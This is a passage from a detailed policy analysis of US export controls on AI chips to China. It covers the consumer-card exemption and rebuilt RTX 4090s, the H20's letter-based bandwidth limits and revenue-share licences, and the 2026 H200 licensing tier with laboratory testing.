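- **Sales material.** Nvidia advertises GeForce cards to gamers and the L40 to companies that run servers. A manufacturer can rewrite a brochure without changing the product.
- **Licence terms.** In 2017 Nvidia added a clause to its GeForce driver licence that barred most data-center use. The clause is good evidence of what Nvidia intended, but it doesn't physically stop anyone.
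- **Form factor.** Many 4090 cards are so bulky that they take up to four slots in a computer. A version with a "blower" cooler takes two, so four or more fit in a server (Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090*). Yet Manli, MSI and AFOX all sold blower versions of the 4090 as ordinary retail products.
- **Memory.** The 4090 has 24 GB and the L40 has 48 GB. More memory lets a card hold a larger AI model, but the exemption sets no limit on it.

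An inspector can count slots and gigabytes of memory, but under this test those counts are only evidence of what the maker intended. Two honest inspectors could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about the category.

The test works tolerably well for Nvidia because the company has a commercial reason to keep the gaming and data-center markets apart. Its data-center cards sell for several times the price of its gaming cards, and it added the driver clause five years before the first AI chip rule. A manufacturer that earned the same on both products, or that took instructions from a government, would not have this reason.

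### Gaming cards rebuilt for servers

Within weeks of the 2023 rule, reports appeared that Chinese factories were converting 4090s for data-center use. Workers took the cards apart, moved the AD102 chip to a new, more compact circuit board and fitted a two-slot blower cooler. They sold the leftover boards and coolers second-hand, sometimes for less than $50. *Chinese companies are dismantling RTX 4090 cards to circumvent US ban* describes photographs of a disassembly line with cards from ASUS, PNY, Colorful, Palit and Zotac, and adds that the factories labelled the finished products "AI Cards".

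Chinese buyers had stockpiled the chips before the rule took effect, and Nvidia is believed to have prioritized shipments to China in that period, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Chinese factories disassemble Nvidia gaming GPUs to make AI accelerators*. So many of these cards were probably exported legally.

The scale is much less certain than the practice. TechSpot traces the reports to an insider on a Baidu forum. Sumability's *Chinese Factories Repurposing Thousands of Nvidia Gaming GPUs for AI Use*, a summary of another outlet's reporting, relays one factory manager's claim to have overseen the disassembly of 1,000 cards in November 2023 and more than 4,000 in December. Even if the claim is true, 4,000 cards have about as much processing power on paper as 1,300 H100s, and much less in practice for training a large model.

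The conversions matter more because they changed the evidence of what the card was made for. A gaming card's size and cooler are signs that its maker did not design it for servers, but a workshop could replace both and then relabel the card for data centers. That label can have legal consequences, because BIS requires authorization for transfers of controlled chips inside China as well as for exports to China. The notification exception covers a 4090 transferred within China as a gaming card, without requiring notice. If a workshop sells the same chip for data centers, the exception arguably no longer applies. BIS has few ways to enforce that distinction in a Chinese workshop.

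### Industry's objections to tests of purpose

The exemption was new in October 2023, so the comments BIS answered in that rule were about the 2022 version. Several bear on the same problem. One commenter asked BIS to replace the phrase "specially designed" in the new entries with technical parameters, and cited a 1951 principle of COCOM, the Western bloc's Cold War export-control committee. BIS refused, replying that it needed the phrase to define the intended scope and that COCOM had been defunct since 1994.

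Another commenter asked about a router or switch component that itself met the technical thresholds. BIS answered that it had not meant the controls to cover telecommunications equipment or parts designed for it. It gave a similar answer about network security appliances and DNA sequencers, which it does not classify as general-purpose computers. So BIS was already sorting some products by purpose before it wrote the exemption for consumer chips.

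A third commenter warned that the US would struggle to keep its lead if it restricted companies from selling consumer technologies worldwide. BIS promised regular reviews. In reply to a comment on the benefits of trade, it wrote that China's policy of fusing its military and civilian sectors made it much harder to identify transactions that were only for civilian use. That view fits awkwardly with the agency's exemption of chips based on the market their makers intended them for.

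BIS seems to have known the test was loose. In the same rule, it asked the public how to define more specifically which chips are not designed or marketed for data centers, and accepted comments until 18 December 2023. The 2025 text of 3A090 still had the exemption, with the same two conditions.

### An exemption that a rival could check

Suppose two rival states agreed to limit chips by TPP and density, with an exemption for consumer products like the one in US law. One state could then make a million "gaming cards" with a TPP of 4,700 each and buy them itself. Together they would have the TPP of almost 300,000 H200s. The other state could verify the TPP of any card it examined, but it could not measure the intended market, and it could do little to punish a foreign manufacturer for misstating it. By the time the cards turned up in a data center, the first state would already have used the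 exemption to get them.

Dropping the exemption would be worse for ordinary trade. Nvidia's RTX 4070, a mid-range gaming card that cost $599 at its launch in 2023, scores about 1,865 and has a density of about 6.3. Without the exemption, it would fall in 3A090.a alongside the H100. Manufacturers ship tens of millions of desktop graphics cards a year, and the share above these thresholds grows with each generation. Two governments that agreed to a rule without the exemption would have to track millions of cards in homes and internet cafés, most of which will never be put to a dangerous use. They would probably either stop enforcing the agreement or raise its thresholds until it missed many data-center chips.

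A better exemption would depend on a feature of the hardware. BIS asked for proposals of this kind in 2023. Its example was a product in which a set of up to 256 AI chips could communicate freely with one another, but communication with anything outside the set would be limited to 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Each chip would hold a secret key in tamperproof silicon and use it to prove to the others that it belonged to the set. Such products could train small or medium-sized models but would be hard to combine into a cluster that could train a very large one.

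Inspectors from either state could test a limit like this on a sample, however the card was marketed. The limit would have to be in the chip itself, since the workshops that rebuilt the 4090 replaced almost everything else, and it would have to be far tighter than the 600 GB/s condition of 2022. Each state would also have to trust that the other's manufacturer had not kept a way to switch the limit off, which is harder to check than a card's speed. Even so, the two sides would be disagreeing about a circuit they could both examine rather than about what a company meant to sell.

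## The H20: below every threshold, then controlled by letter

Within weeks of the October 2023 rule, Nvidia had prepared three data-center chips for China to replace the A800 and H800. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, published their specifications that November, before Nvidia announced the chips. The H20 uses the same large die as the H100, the L20 uses the die of the RTX 4090, and the L2 uses the smaller die of the RTX 4070.

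| | H20 | L20 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 8-bit operations, trillions per second | 296 | 239 | 193 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 1,912 | 1,544 |
| Die area, square millimetres | 814 | 609 | 294.5 |
| Performance density | 2.91 | 3.14 | 5.24 |
| Nearest threshold | TPP of 2,400 | Density of 3.2 | TPP of 1,600 |
| Margin below it | 1.3% | 1.9% | 3.5% |

Each chip is just below a different threshold. At 2,400 TPP, the H20 would have fallen under 3A090.b, because its density is above 1.6. The L20 would have reached the density threshold of 3.2 at about 1,948 TPP. The L2 is far too dense to avoid controls at 1,600 TPP, so Nvidia kept it below that. On these figures, none of the three needed a licence, or even a notification, for export to China.

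The rule did make the H20 expensive to produce. The H20 scores 2,368, so it needed more than 740 square millimetres of advanced silicon to stay under a density of 3.2. Nvidia therefore had to use a full-size H100 die for a chip with 15% of the H100's score.

On 2 December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, told a defense conference in California that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line and the result let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." But the department did not restrict the H20 during the rest of her term, and Nvidia sold it in China through most of 2024. The licence requirement came sixteen months after the speech, under another president.

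### What TPP leaves out

TPP doesn't include memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. When a language model writes text, fetching data is often slower than the calculation. Nvidia cut the H20's calculating speed but gave it 96 GB of memory with a bandwidth of about 4,000 GB/s, compared with 80 GB and 3,350 GB/s on the standard H100. As with the H800, Nvidia reduced only the capabilities that the rule counted.

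A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip reads the model's parameters from memory and does roughly two operations with each of them. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, running on a single chip:

- Reading 70 GB takes 17.5 milliseconds on an H20 and 20.9 on an H100.
- Doing 140 billion operations takes 0.47 milliseconds on an H20 and 0.07 on an H100.

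The chip can do both at once, so the slower step determines its speed. For a single user, the H20 produces text about 19% faster than a chip with almost seven times its TPP.

But companies that run chatbots usually serve many users at once. The chip then reads the parameters once and uses them for everybody's next token, so the reading time stays the same while the amount of calculation grows with each added user.

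| Users served together | H20, milliseconds per token | H100, milliseconds per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 | 20.9 |
| 32 | 17.5 | 20.9 |
| 64 | 30.3 | 20.9 |
| 256 | 121 | 20.9 |

In this simplified model, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 users. The model leaves out the stored record of each conversation, which the chip must also read for every token. Long conversations therefore favour the H20, as does its larger memory.

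Published comparisons differ for the same reason. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2023 that one of the new chips was over 20% faster than the H100 at running large language models. That is close to the ratio of the two chips' memory bandwidths, so the figure probably applies to jobs limited by memory bandwidth.

Measurements from large deployments look much worse for the H20. In May 2025 the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, reported about 22,300 output tokens per second from each eight-chip H100 server running DeepSeek's largest model. That September, engineers working with SGLang at the Chinese company Ant Group reported about 5,700 from each H20 server, roughly a quarter as many. The tests used different prompt lengths (2,000 tokens for the H100s, 4,096 for the H20s) and different response-time targets, so the ratio is approximate.

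The H20 was also weak at training. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* (Lewis, 2026) describes the H200 as six times more powerful than the H20, and its TPP score is 6.7 times as high. If H20s had trained DeepSeek-V3 as efficiently as the H800s did, the 57-day run would have taken more than a year on the same number of chips. But Nvidia kept NVLink at 900 GB/s, the H100's full speed and more than twice the H800's, because BIS had dropped the interconnect condition. An H20 cluster would therefore have spent less time waiting for data to move between chips.

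Whether the H20 exposed a loophole depends on what the 2023 rule was for. BIS wrote the thresholds mainly with the training of large models in mind, and by that standard the formula worked. The case for controlling the H20 grew stronger in late 2024 and early 2025, when developers began to release "reasoning" models, which need more computing power each time someone uses them because they write out long chains of intermediate steps. Training these models also involves generating large numbers of trial answers, so a chip that is good at producing text can help train them.

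BIS had already recognized the importance of memory when it controlled exports of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. But the control exempts memory packaged with a processor, so a Chinese buyer could still get high-bandwidth memory by buying the H20.

### The letters of April 2025

On 9 April 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported that the White House had dropped a plan to restrict the H20, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at President Trump's club in Florida. The same day, according to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), the government told the company it needed a licence to export the chip to China and the other countries in group D:5, or to companies headquartered in any of them. The requirement also covered any other circuit "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". On 14 April the government added that the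 requirement would last indefinitely, and Nvidia told its shareholders the next day.

The government's stated reason was the risk that somebody might use the chips in a supercomputer in China, or divert them to one. That wording closely follows the provision that lets BIS impose a licence requirement by notice. But the regulations define a supercomputer by how much computing power it fits into a limited space, not by bandwidth. One way to qualify is to reach 200,000 trillion operations per second at 32 bits, which by the published specifications takes about 4,550 H20s (at 44 trillion each) but only about 3,350 L20s (at 59.8 trillion each). Yet the letter singled out the H20. BIS may have reasoned that chips with fast memory and fast links work better together in a supercomputer, which is true, but it published no such explanation.

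AMD was in the same position with the MI308, a version of its MI300 data-center chip for the Chinese market. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025) describes a new licence requirement for "certain semiconductor products" and says the company's initial assessment found that the MI308 was covered. This suggests that AMD received a set of limits and had to compare its products with them. AMD did not tell shareholders what the limits were. Nellis and Freifeld's Reuters report, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, says the Commerce Department publicly confirmed that the requirement applied to the MI308 and equivalent chips.

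Both companies had large stocks of chips that few other customers wanted. Nvidia predicted charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments, and the actual charge was $4.5 billion. Nvidia (2025) had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. AMD (2025) took a charge of about $800 million in the following quarter and made an operating loss of $134 million. Without the charge, it would have made an operating profit. Nvidia could still legally sell the H20 elsewhere, and in its next quarter Nvidia (2025) sold about $650 million of them, without restriction, to a customer outside China.

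### Limits that BIS did not publish

The numbers reached the public through a third manufacturer. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Intel had told Chinese customers its AI chips would need a licence if they met any one of these conditions:

- memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more;
- input and output bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s or more;
- a combined total of 1,700 GB/s or more.

Unlike under the 2022 rule, meeting any one condition is enough for a chip to be controlled, so a designer has to stay under all three limits. Without the combined limit, a company could take a chip almost to the maximum on both measures, for a total of nearly 2,500 GB/s.

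The table applies these limits to Nvidia's chips for China. Like the 2022 rule, it counts data transfer in both directions over the connections to other chips and to the host computer. It uses the standard host connection speed for each generation.

| Chip | Memory, GB/s | Input and output, GB/s | Total, GB/s | Over a reported limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 4,000 | 1,028 | 5,028 | Yes |
| L20 | 864 | 64 | 928 | No |
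| L2 | 300 | 64 | 364 | No |
| RTX 5090 D | 1,792 | 128 | 1,920 | Yes |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | 1,344 | 128 | 1,472 | No |
| RTX Pro 6000D | 1,398 | 128 | 1,526 | No |

If the reported limits are right, Nvidia's public description of them was misleading. Someone who read only the company's filing would conclude that a chip with slightly less memory bandwidth than the H20, say 3,900 GB/s, needed no licence, but the reported limit is about a third of that. The H20's links are slightly too slow to exceed the interconnect limit on their own.

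Professional analysts got the memory bandwidth limit wrong too. In May 2025 Reuters cited an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that the new rules capped it at 1,700 to 1,800 GB/s. Jefferies may have mistaken the combined limit for the memory limit. An outside firm that designed a chip to that estimate would have exceeded the real limit by more than 20%.

Nvidia knew the limits and designed to stay just within them. That August, Reuters reported that the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation and server card for China, had a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, which is 0.14% below the limit. That margin is narrower than any of the three 2023 chips had. The worldwide version, the RTX Pro 6000, has a bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s.

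The limits also affected gaming cards. Nvidia had designed the RTX 5090 D to stay below 4,800 TPP, but its memory was too fast for the new limits. In August 2025 Nvidia introduced the RTX 5090 D V2, which has the same advertised AI speed but 24 GB of memory instead of 32, and a narrower memory connection that carries 25% less data. So the letter's limits seem to have applied without the consumer exemption in the published rule, and gamers lost some performance because of a risk about supercomputers.

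### Licences for a share of revenue

The government reversed its policy after about fourteen weeks. In mid-July 2025 Nvidia announced that officials had assured the company that they would grant licences for the H20, and AMD reported the same assurance for its MI308. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the broadcaster CNBC that the change was part of a trade deal with China over rare-earth magnets. He also argued that the H20 was far from Nvidia's best chip, and that the US benefited if Chinese developers kept using American technology.

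The H20's specifications did not change between April and July, and the licence requirement stayed in force. Only the answer to the third question in the licensing process, how BIS would judge an application, had changed. A state that treats a chip's status as something to trade for magnets will struggle to persuade a rival that the status reflects a technical finding about risk.

In Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), its finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had begun reviewing licences in late July and that some Chinese customers had received them, but that Nvidia had shipped nothing yet. AMD was also waiting, and DIGITIMES Asia's *AMD says US export license review delays MI308 GPU shipments to China* reports that AMD left the MI308 out of its revenue forecast.

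On 11 August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales, and said he had first asked for 20%. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other companies, according to Fortune (2025). But Kress described the 15% as an "expectation" that officials had expressed, and noted that the government had published no regulation requiring it. In a filing quoted by Capital Brief, Nvidia warned that a request for a share of its revenue might expose it to litigation.

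The legal objections rest on the US Constitution and the Export Control Reform Act. The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on articles exported from a state, and in 1998 the Supreme Court applied that ban to a charge on exported cargo because the charge was not a fair price for a service to the exporter. A percentage of revenue has the same weakness. The Act forbids BIS from charging a fee in connection with a licence application.

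The government has possible answers to the first objection. It could call the payments voluntary, or argue that chips shipped from Taiwan to China are not exported from any American state. Neither answer deals convincingly with the statute, which bars fees wherever the goods start their journey. But the companies best placed to sue were the two that wanted the licences, and they had little reason to attack the terms on which they were getting them. (When the government later sought a 25% share of H200 sales, it used an import tariff, which Lewis describes as a workaround for the ban on export taxes.)

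Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, argued that putting a price on security concerns made them look negotiable. If H20s in a Chinese supercomputer endanger the United States, a payment to the Treasury does not reduce the danger. Lutnick's argument about keeping Chinese developers on American technology does give a reason to allow the sales, but that reason would be just as good without the 15% payment.

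The licences produced little revenue to share. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, from its annual report for the year to January 2026, puts H20 revenue under the licences at about $60 million. The government's 15% share would be $9 million. In August 2026 Nvidia told shareholders that it had been "unable to sell our H20 inventory", presumably meaning most of it. AMD did better, reporting about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025.

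### Beijing's objections to the same chip

The Chinese government caused most of the lost sales after August 2025. On 31 July, about two weeks after the American reversal, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained "backdoors", meaning hidden features that would let an outsider track the chip or shut it down. Members of the US Congress had proposed laws requiring location tracking in exported chips, and Nvidia linked the Chinese government's questions to those proposals. The company replied publicly that its chips had no backdoors.

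Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had also told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had fitted closely to the American limits. In November Kress told investors that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" because of geopolitics and stronger Chinese competitors, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025).

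Lewis gives two explanations for Beijing's resistance. China wanted its technology companies to buy chips from domestic manufacturers such as Huawei, and some experts thought it was also holding out for better American chips. Trump's approval of H200 sales in December gave the second explanation some support, but China restricted those purchases too, which fits the first explanation better. Beijing's security questions may also have been sincere, since American bills to put tracking in chips gave it some reason to ask whether tracking was already there.

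China's antitrust regulator raised a different objection. When Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020, China approved the purchase on condition that Nvidia treat Chinese customers fairly. On 15 September 2025 the regulator published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken this condition by offering China "degraded products", chips that Nvidia had altered to comply with US export controls.

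Nvidia said in August 2026 that it could not create a competitive data-center product for wide distribution in China that both the US and Chinese governments would approve. China had also endorsed its own energy-efficiency standard, which could rule out chips that passed every American test. A company can design a chip to satisfy two sets of limits if it knows both and they leave room for a workable design, but not if one government objects to the chip because it satisfies the other's limits.

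### A letter compared with a published rule

BIS controlled the H20 by letter, as it had the A100 and H100 in August 2022. It could instead have added a bandwidth threshold to 3A090.

The usual reason for a letter is speed. Nvidia had to stop shipping on the day it heard, while the 2023 rule gave most exporters 30 days. Chinese companies were already buying billions of dollars' worth of H20s each quarter and would have bought more if given a long warning. But BIS can also put a published rule into force quickly, as it did in October 2022. It explained in 2023 that the purpose of an interim final rule is to let it impose controls immediately and amend them after reading public comments. A letter mainly saves the weeks or months needed to draft and explain a rule, but the government had taken sixteen months to act on Raimondo's warning.

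Letters give much worse notice. Nvidia learned the terms on 9 April, its shareholders learned part of them six days later, and everyone else had to rely on an account of Intel's message to its customers. If the recipients had been privately held companies, the public might have learned nothing. The problem has outlasted the dispute over the H20. In August 2026 Nvidia listed four measures that US controls on China use: TPP, performance density, interconnect bandwidth and memory bandwidth. The chip thresholds in 3A090.a and 3A090.b use only the first two. BIS published a memory-bandwidth test in January 2026, but for deciding which licence applications to treat more favourably. The interconnect limit probably still comes from the letters. A Chinese official could therefore do every calculation in the regulations correctly and still be wrong about which chips the US restricts.

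When BIS controls a chip by letter, equal treatment of exporters depends on who receives one. A published threshold applies to every exporter, whereas a letter binds its recipient. BIS seems to have covered the main American manufacturers in 2025, since Nvidia, AMD and Intel all described new requirements. But the letters may not have bound a reseller that already had H20s in Singapore and had received nothing from BIS. The reseller would still have broken the rules if it knew the chips were going into a Chinese supercomputer, but if it didn't know, it may have been free to ship them.

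Rules and letters are open to similar challenges in court. The 2018 Act exempts BIS's export-control decisions, whether made by rule or by letter, from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. BIS's own appeals procedure may slightly favour the recipient of a letter, because a company can ask BIS to reconsider an administrative action but not a regulation. Neither Nvidia nor AMD is known to have challenged its letter. Both applied for licences, which was quicker and didn't antagonize the agency that would decide on them.

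The larger difference is that when BIS publishes a rule, outside engineers can check the thresholds against real chips and point out mistakes. In 2023 BIS agreed that consulting industry can reduce unintended consequences, and commenters on the first rule had found real faults in the arithmetic. If BIS had invited public comment on the bandwidth limits, commenters would probably have raised the gaming cards, and somebody might have asked why a rule about supercomputers covered the H20 but not the L20. BIS would have had to answer, or at least publish its reasons for not answering.

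The uncertainty also hurts companies. Nvidia told shareholders in May 2026 that a new product may face new controls by the time it is ready for market, as happened with the H20. It also complained of "incorrect allegations" that it followed the letter of the rules but not their spirit. The complaint is fair, because a numerical threshold is supposed to define what companies may sell, and the H20 was on the permitted side of it. Raimondo would presumably answer that a government can't let a rival acquire a dangerous capability just because its formula left out memory. Both positions are reasonable, and a published rule that the government could amend quickly would largely satisfy both.

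Two states that had agreed on a rating would need such a procedure even more than BIS does. TPP stopped being a good measure of a chip's usefulness after about a year and a half, when developers found new ways to use chips that were good at generating text. If every change to the formula required a new treaty, the rating would soon miss chips that mattered. But neither state could let the other add a limit by private letter, because it couldn't tell whether the other was correcting the formula or seeking leverage in a trade dispute, and the US may have been doing both with the H20.

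## The H200 and MI325X: a licensing tier with laboratory testing

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China in return for a 25% payment to the US government. Five weeks later BIS wrote the policy into its regulations, and this time it published the limits. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, BIS reviews an application to send a chip to China or Macau case by case if the chip is below both of these limits:

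- a TPP of 21,000;
- a total DRAM bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s, which covers the chip's traffic with all its memory chips, inside the package or outside it.

The H200 stayed in 3A090.a and still needed a licence. Only the standard for judging applications changed. The previous standard, a presumption of denial, still applies to any chip that reaches either limit.

The easing applied only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for H200s shipped directly from Taiwan to Shanghai, and for those sent to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Beijing than for one abroad, where American officials could have visited more easily.

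### How closely the limits fit

BIS gives two examples of chips that qualify, the H200 and AMD's competing MI325X. AMD's published specifications for the MI325X list 1,307.4 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second:

1,307.4 × 16 = 20,918 TPP

That is 0.4% below the limit. The MI325X reaches this speed at a clock rate of 2.1 gigahertz, and about 8 megahertz more would take it to 21,000. The table compares it with other data-center chips, using the manufacturers' figures. (The last column concerns the tariff that collects the 25% payment.)

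| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Below both limits? | Within a tariff band? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 NVL | 13,368 | 4,800 | Yes | No |
| AMD MI300X | 20,918 | 5,300 | Yes | No |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No | No |

The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, is 71% over the first limit and 23% over the second.

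BIS published no technical reason for either number, and it almost certainly chose the products before the numbers. The limit of 21,000 is 0.4% above the score of the MI325X, one of the two chips the government had decided to allow. That would be a remarkable coincidence if the limit had come from a study of military risk. A limit of 16,000 would have been enough if BIS had wanted to admit only the H200 and weaker chips. BIS describes the qualifying chips as "the Nvidia H200 and its equivalents", but the MI325X is 32% more powerful than the H200 by BIS's own measure. Trump had said that the same approach would apply to chips from AMD, Intel and other companies, but Intel's Gaudi 3 is well over the limit, even though its memory is slower than the H200's. It scores about 29,000 by its launch specifications because it is as fast at 16 bits as at 8.

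It had reasons to use numbers anyway. A numerical limit admits older chips and other manufacturers' chips without a new rule for each, and lets a company know in advance whether its product qualifies. But it can also admit chips that nobody considered when setting it. For example, a chip with only one of the B200's two large dies would score about 18,000 and have a memory bandwidth of about 4,000 GB/s. It would meet both limits, although the United States still bars exports of Blackwell chips to China.

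BIS's summary of the rule would exclude such a chip, because it limits the policy to products that were commercially available in the United States when the rule appeared. The regulatory text requires information on how many units American customers have received, but it contains no such cut-off date. It does cap exports to China at half of US shipments of the same product, so the cap for a chip made only for China would be zero. The H800, for example, is below both limits but would fail for this reason. To use the new tier for a cut-down Blackwell chip, Nvidia would have to sell two in the United States for every one it sent to China, and few American customers would want them. The cap discourages China-market variants more than any threshold BIS had published before.

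### The 25% charge

The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that the government collects the payment as an import tariff, which Trump imposed by proclamation on 14 January. The BIS rule does not mention the payment, but it requires a laboratory in the United States to test the H200 before export. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, so it has to enter the country for testing, and the importer pays 25% of its value. Reuters had reported a price of about $27,000 for an H200. If the importer declares the full price, the tariff would be about $6,750 per chip.

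The tariff applies only to chips in one of two narrow bands, according to the law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*:

- TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s;
- TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s.

The H200 is in the first band and the MI325X is in the second. Both bands have a minimum as well as a maximum, which makes sense for picking out two products but not for measuring a danger that grows with performance. The first band also excludes two chips closely related to the H200. On Nvidia's published speeds, the H200 NVL card scores too low and the H100's memory is too slow. Both could apparently qualify for case-by-case review without being subject to the tariff.

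The proclamation exempts chips imported for American data centers, research, startups and several other domestic purposes. The Congressional Research Service finds it unclear whether any chip that stays in the country will be taxed. That weakens the legal case for the tariff. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, the statute behind it, lets a president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security, and a charge on goods that are only passing through does little to adjust imports. A court could also use the statutory ban on licence fees, already an objection to the H20 deal, against the tariff, even though the fee is collected under another law.

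The government's defenders can reply that the tariff might apply to some chips for domestic use, that Nvidia could avoid it by making the chips in America, and that courts have usually deferred to presidents on tariffs. No court appears to have interpreted the ban on licence fees, so a lawsuit's outcome would be hard to predict.

The Congressional Research Service quotes press reporting that it is "widely accepted" that the chips are reviewed in the United States in order to collect the tariff. The rule's design supports this view, because a laboratory in Taiwan could take the same measurements, but BIS would still presume denial for a chip shipped from there. Although testing in the United States also lets BIS inspect the laboratory and customs officers stop a shipment, the government could not have charged an import tariff on chips that never entered the country.

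### What the exporter declares

An applicant has to give BIS five specifications for the chip:

- TPP;
- total DRAM bandwidth;
- interconnect bandwidth;
- the capacity of the memory packaged with the processor;
- peak power consumption when the chip runs at its maximum TPP.

These figures describe a chip more fully than TPP and performance density do, and they include the memory and interconnect bandwidth that BIS had used to restrict the H20 by letter. Only TPP and memory bandwidth have limits, but the other figures help identify the product. For instance, if a manufacturer enabled more of a chip's circuits without changing its name, the chip's power consumption would probably rise.

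The applicant must also explain any change to the model's specifications since its launch or since earlier shipments. A rating for a whole model loses its value if the product can change. For example, Nvidia could alter a chip's speed limits in its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, and sell it under the same name. Because the applicant must explain such changes, leaving one out would be a false statement to the government.

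The laboratory checks only the hardware, while most of the rule's other certifications concern the American market and the buyer. Covington (2026), a law firm, counts nine in all. The exporter has to show that sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers. It must also confirm that the chips are not for military use, describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening customers, and list any remote users from China and seven other places. BIS says it will routinely check relevant parts of these certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

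### What the laboratory certifies

To qualify, a laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there, and not be controlled by a company from China or another country in group D:5. It may not own a share of any party to the sale or gain anything from the export except its testing fee. It must also have the expertise to check the exporter's description.

The exporter chooses the laboratory, though, and presumably pays it. A laboratory that wants more work from Nvidia has a reason to avoid awkward findings, even if it owns no Nvidia shares. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest. BIS can respond by revoking a laboratory's qualification "at any time and for any reason", by letter or by a notice on its website. The exporter then loses access to case-by-case review until it notifies BIS that it has found a replacement. The rule doesn't require BIS to hold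 a hearing or give reasons.

The laboratory must confirm that the chips are "at or below" the exporter's declared figures for four of the five specifications (all except power consumption). It then certifies that the exporter's description is accurate, and the exporter must submit the certificate to BIS before shipping. An applicant can get a licence by promising to submit the certificate later, so BIS can approve a sale before the laboratory has tested any chips.

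It is hard to prove that a chip's peak speed is at or below a given figure. If a laboratory runs a program and measures 700 trillion operations per second, it has shown only that the chip can do at least that many. The chip might do more with better software, more cooling or different firmware, and real programs rarely come close to a chip's theoretical maximum.

SemiAnalysis published measurements in December 2024 that show how far a chip's measured speed can fall below its rated speed. At 16 bits, the H200 reached about 720 trillion operations per second, or 73% of its dense figure. AMD's MI300X, which has the same number of processing units and the same peak clock rate as the MI325X, reached about 620 trillion, or 47%. Multiplying these speeds by 16 gives 11,520 for the H200 and 9,920 for the MI300X. The MI300X was slower despite its higher TPP, mostly because of AMD's software at the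 time. A laboratory that relied on speed tests could therefore certify an MI325X as far below 21,000, even though its actual TPP is only 0.4% below that threshold.

To establish an upper limit, the laboratory would have to examine the hardware. It could count the active processing units, find the highest clock rate that the firmware allows, and check that the manufacturer has permanently disabled any spare units. The H200 is easier to check because the same product is sold in the United States. The laboratory could buy one from an ordinary dealer and check that the chips for China match it. The BIS rule leaves the choice of test to the laboratory.

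BIS also does not specify how many chips the laboratory must test. The regulatory text requires a review of every shipment, and the preamble allows the laboratory to choose a representative sample. If a share *f* of the chips in a shipment differ from the declared model, the probability that a random sample of *n* chips includes none of them is about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 750 chips in a shipment of 75,000 are different (1%), a sample of 100 would miss them all 37% of the time, and a sample of 300 would do so about 5% of the time. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect a change to the whole production run, but it can easily miss a few substituted chips. This is reasonable for an export limit, because a few hundred faster chips would add little to China's computing power.

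Even a perfect test would leave out most of what worries the rule's critics, because it can confirm that a chip matches its datasheet but can't show who will use it. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* (2026) describes a *New York Times* investigation of New Matrix, a company that the Commerce Department had cleared to buy H200s. Reporters found its listed address near Beijing empty, and the industrial park's managers had no record of the company.

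The regulations don't require security testing either. BIS promised in its press release that each product's "performance and security" would be tested, but the laboratory only has to confirm performance specifications. Beijing might see the testing itself as a risk. It had already questioned Nvidia about backdoors in the H20, and now an American laboratory, which no Chinese company may control, will have access to every shipment of H200s. A rival state that accepted such tests would want its own experts present, or at least its own sample from the same batch.

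No laboratory appears to have published its results, and the rule does not require publication. Neither BIS nor the exporters are known to have named the laboratories. Nvidia shipped some chips under the policy, so if it complied with the rule, at least one laboratory has tested H200s. Outsiders can't tell how any laboratory tested the chips or whether it ever rejected a batch.

### Half of US shipments, counted two ways

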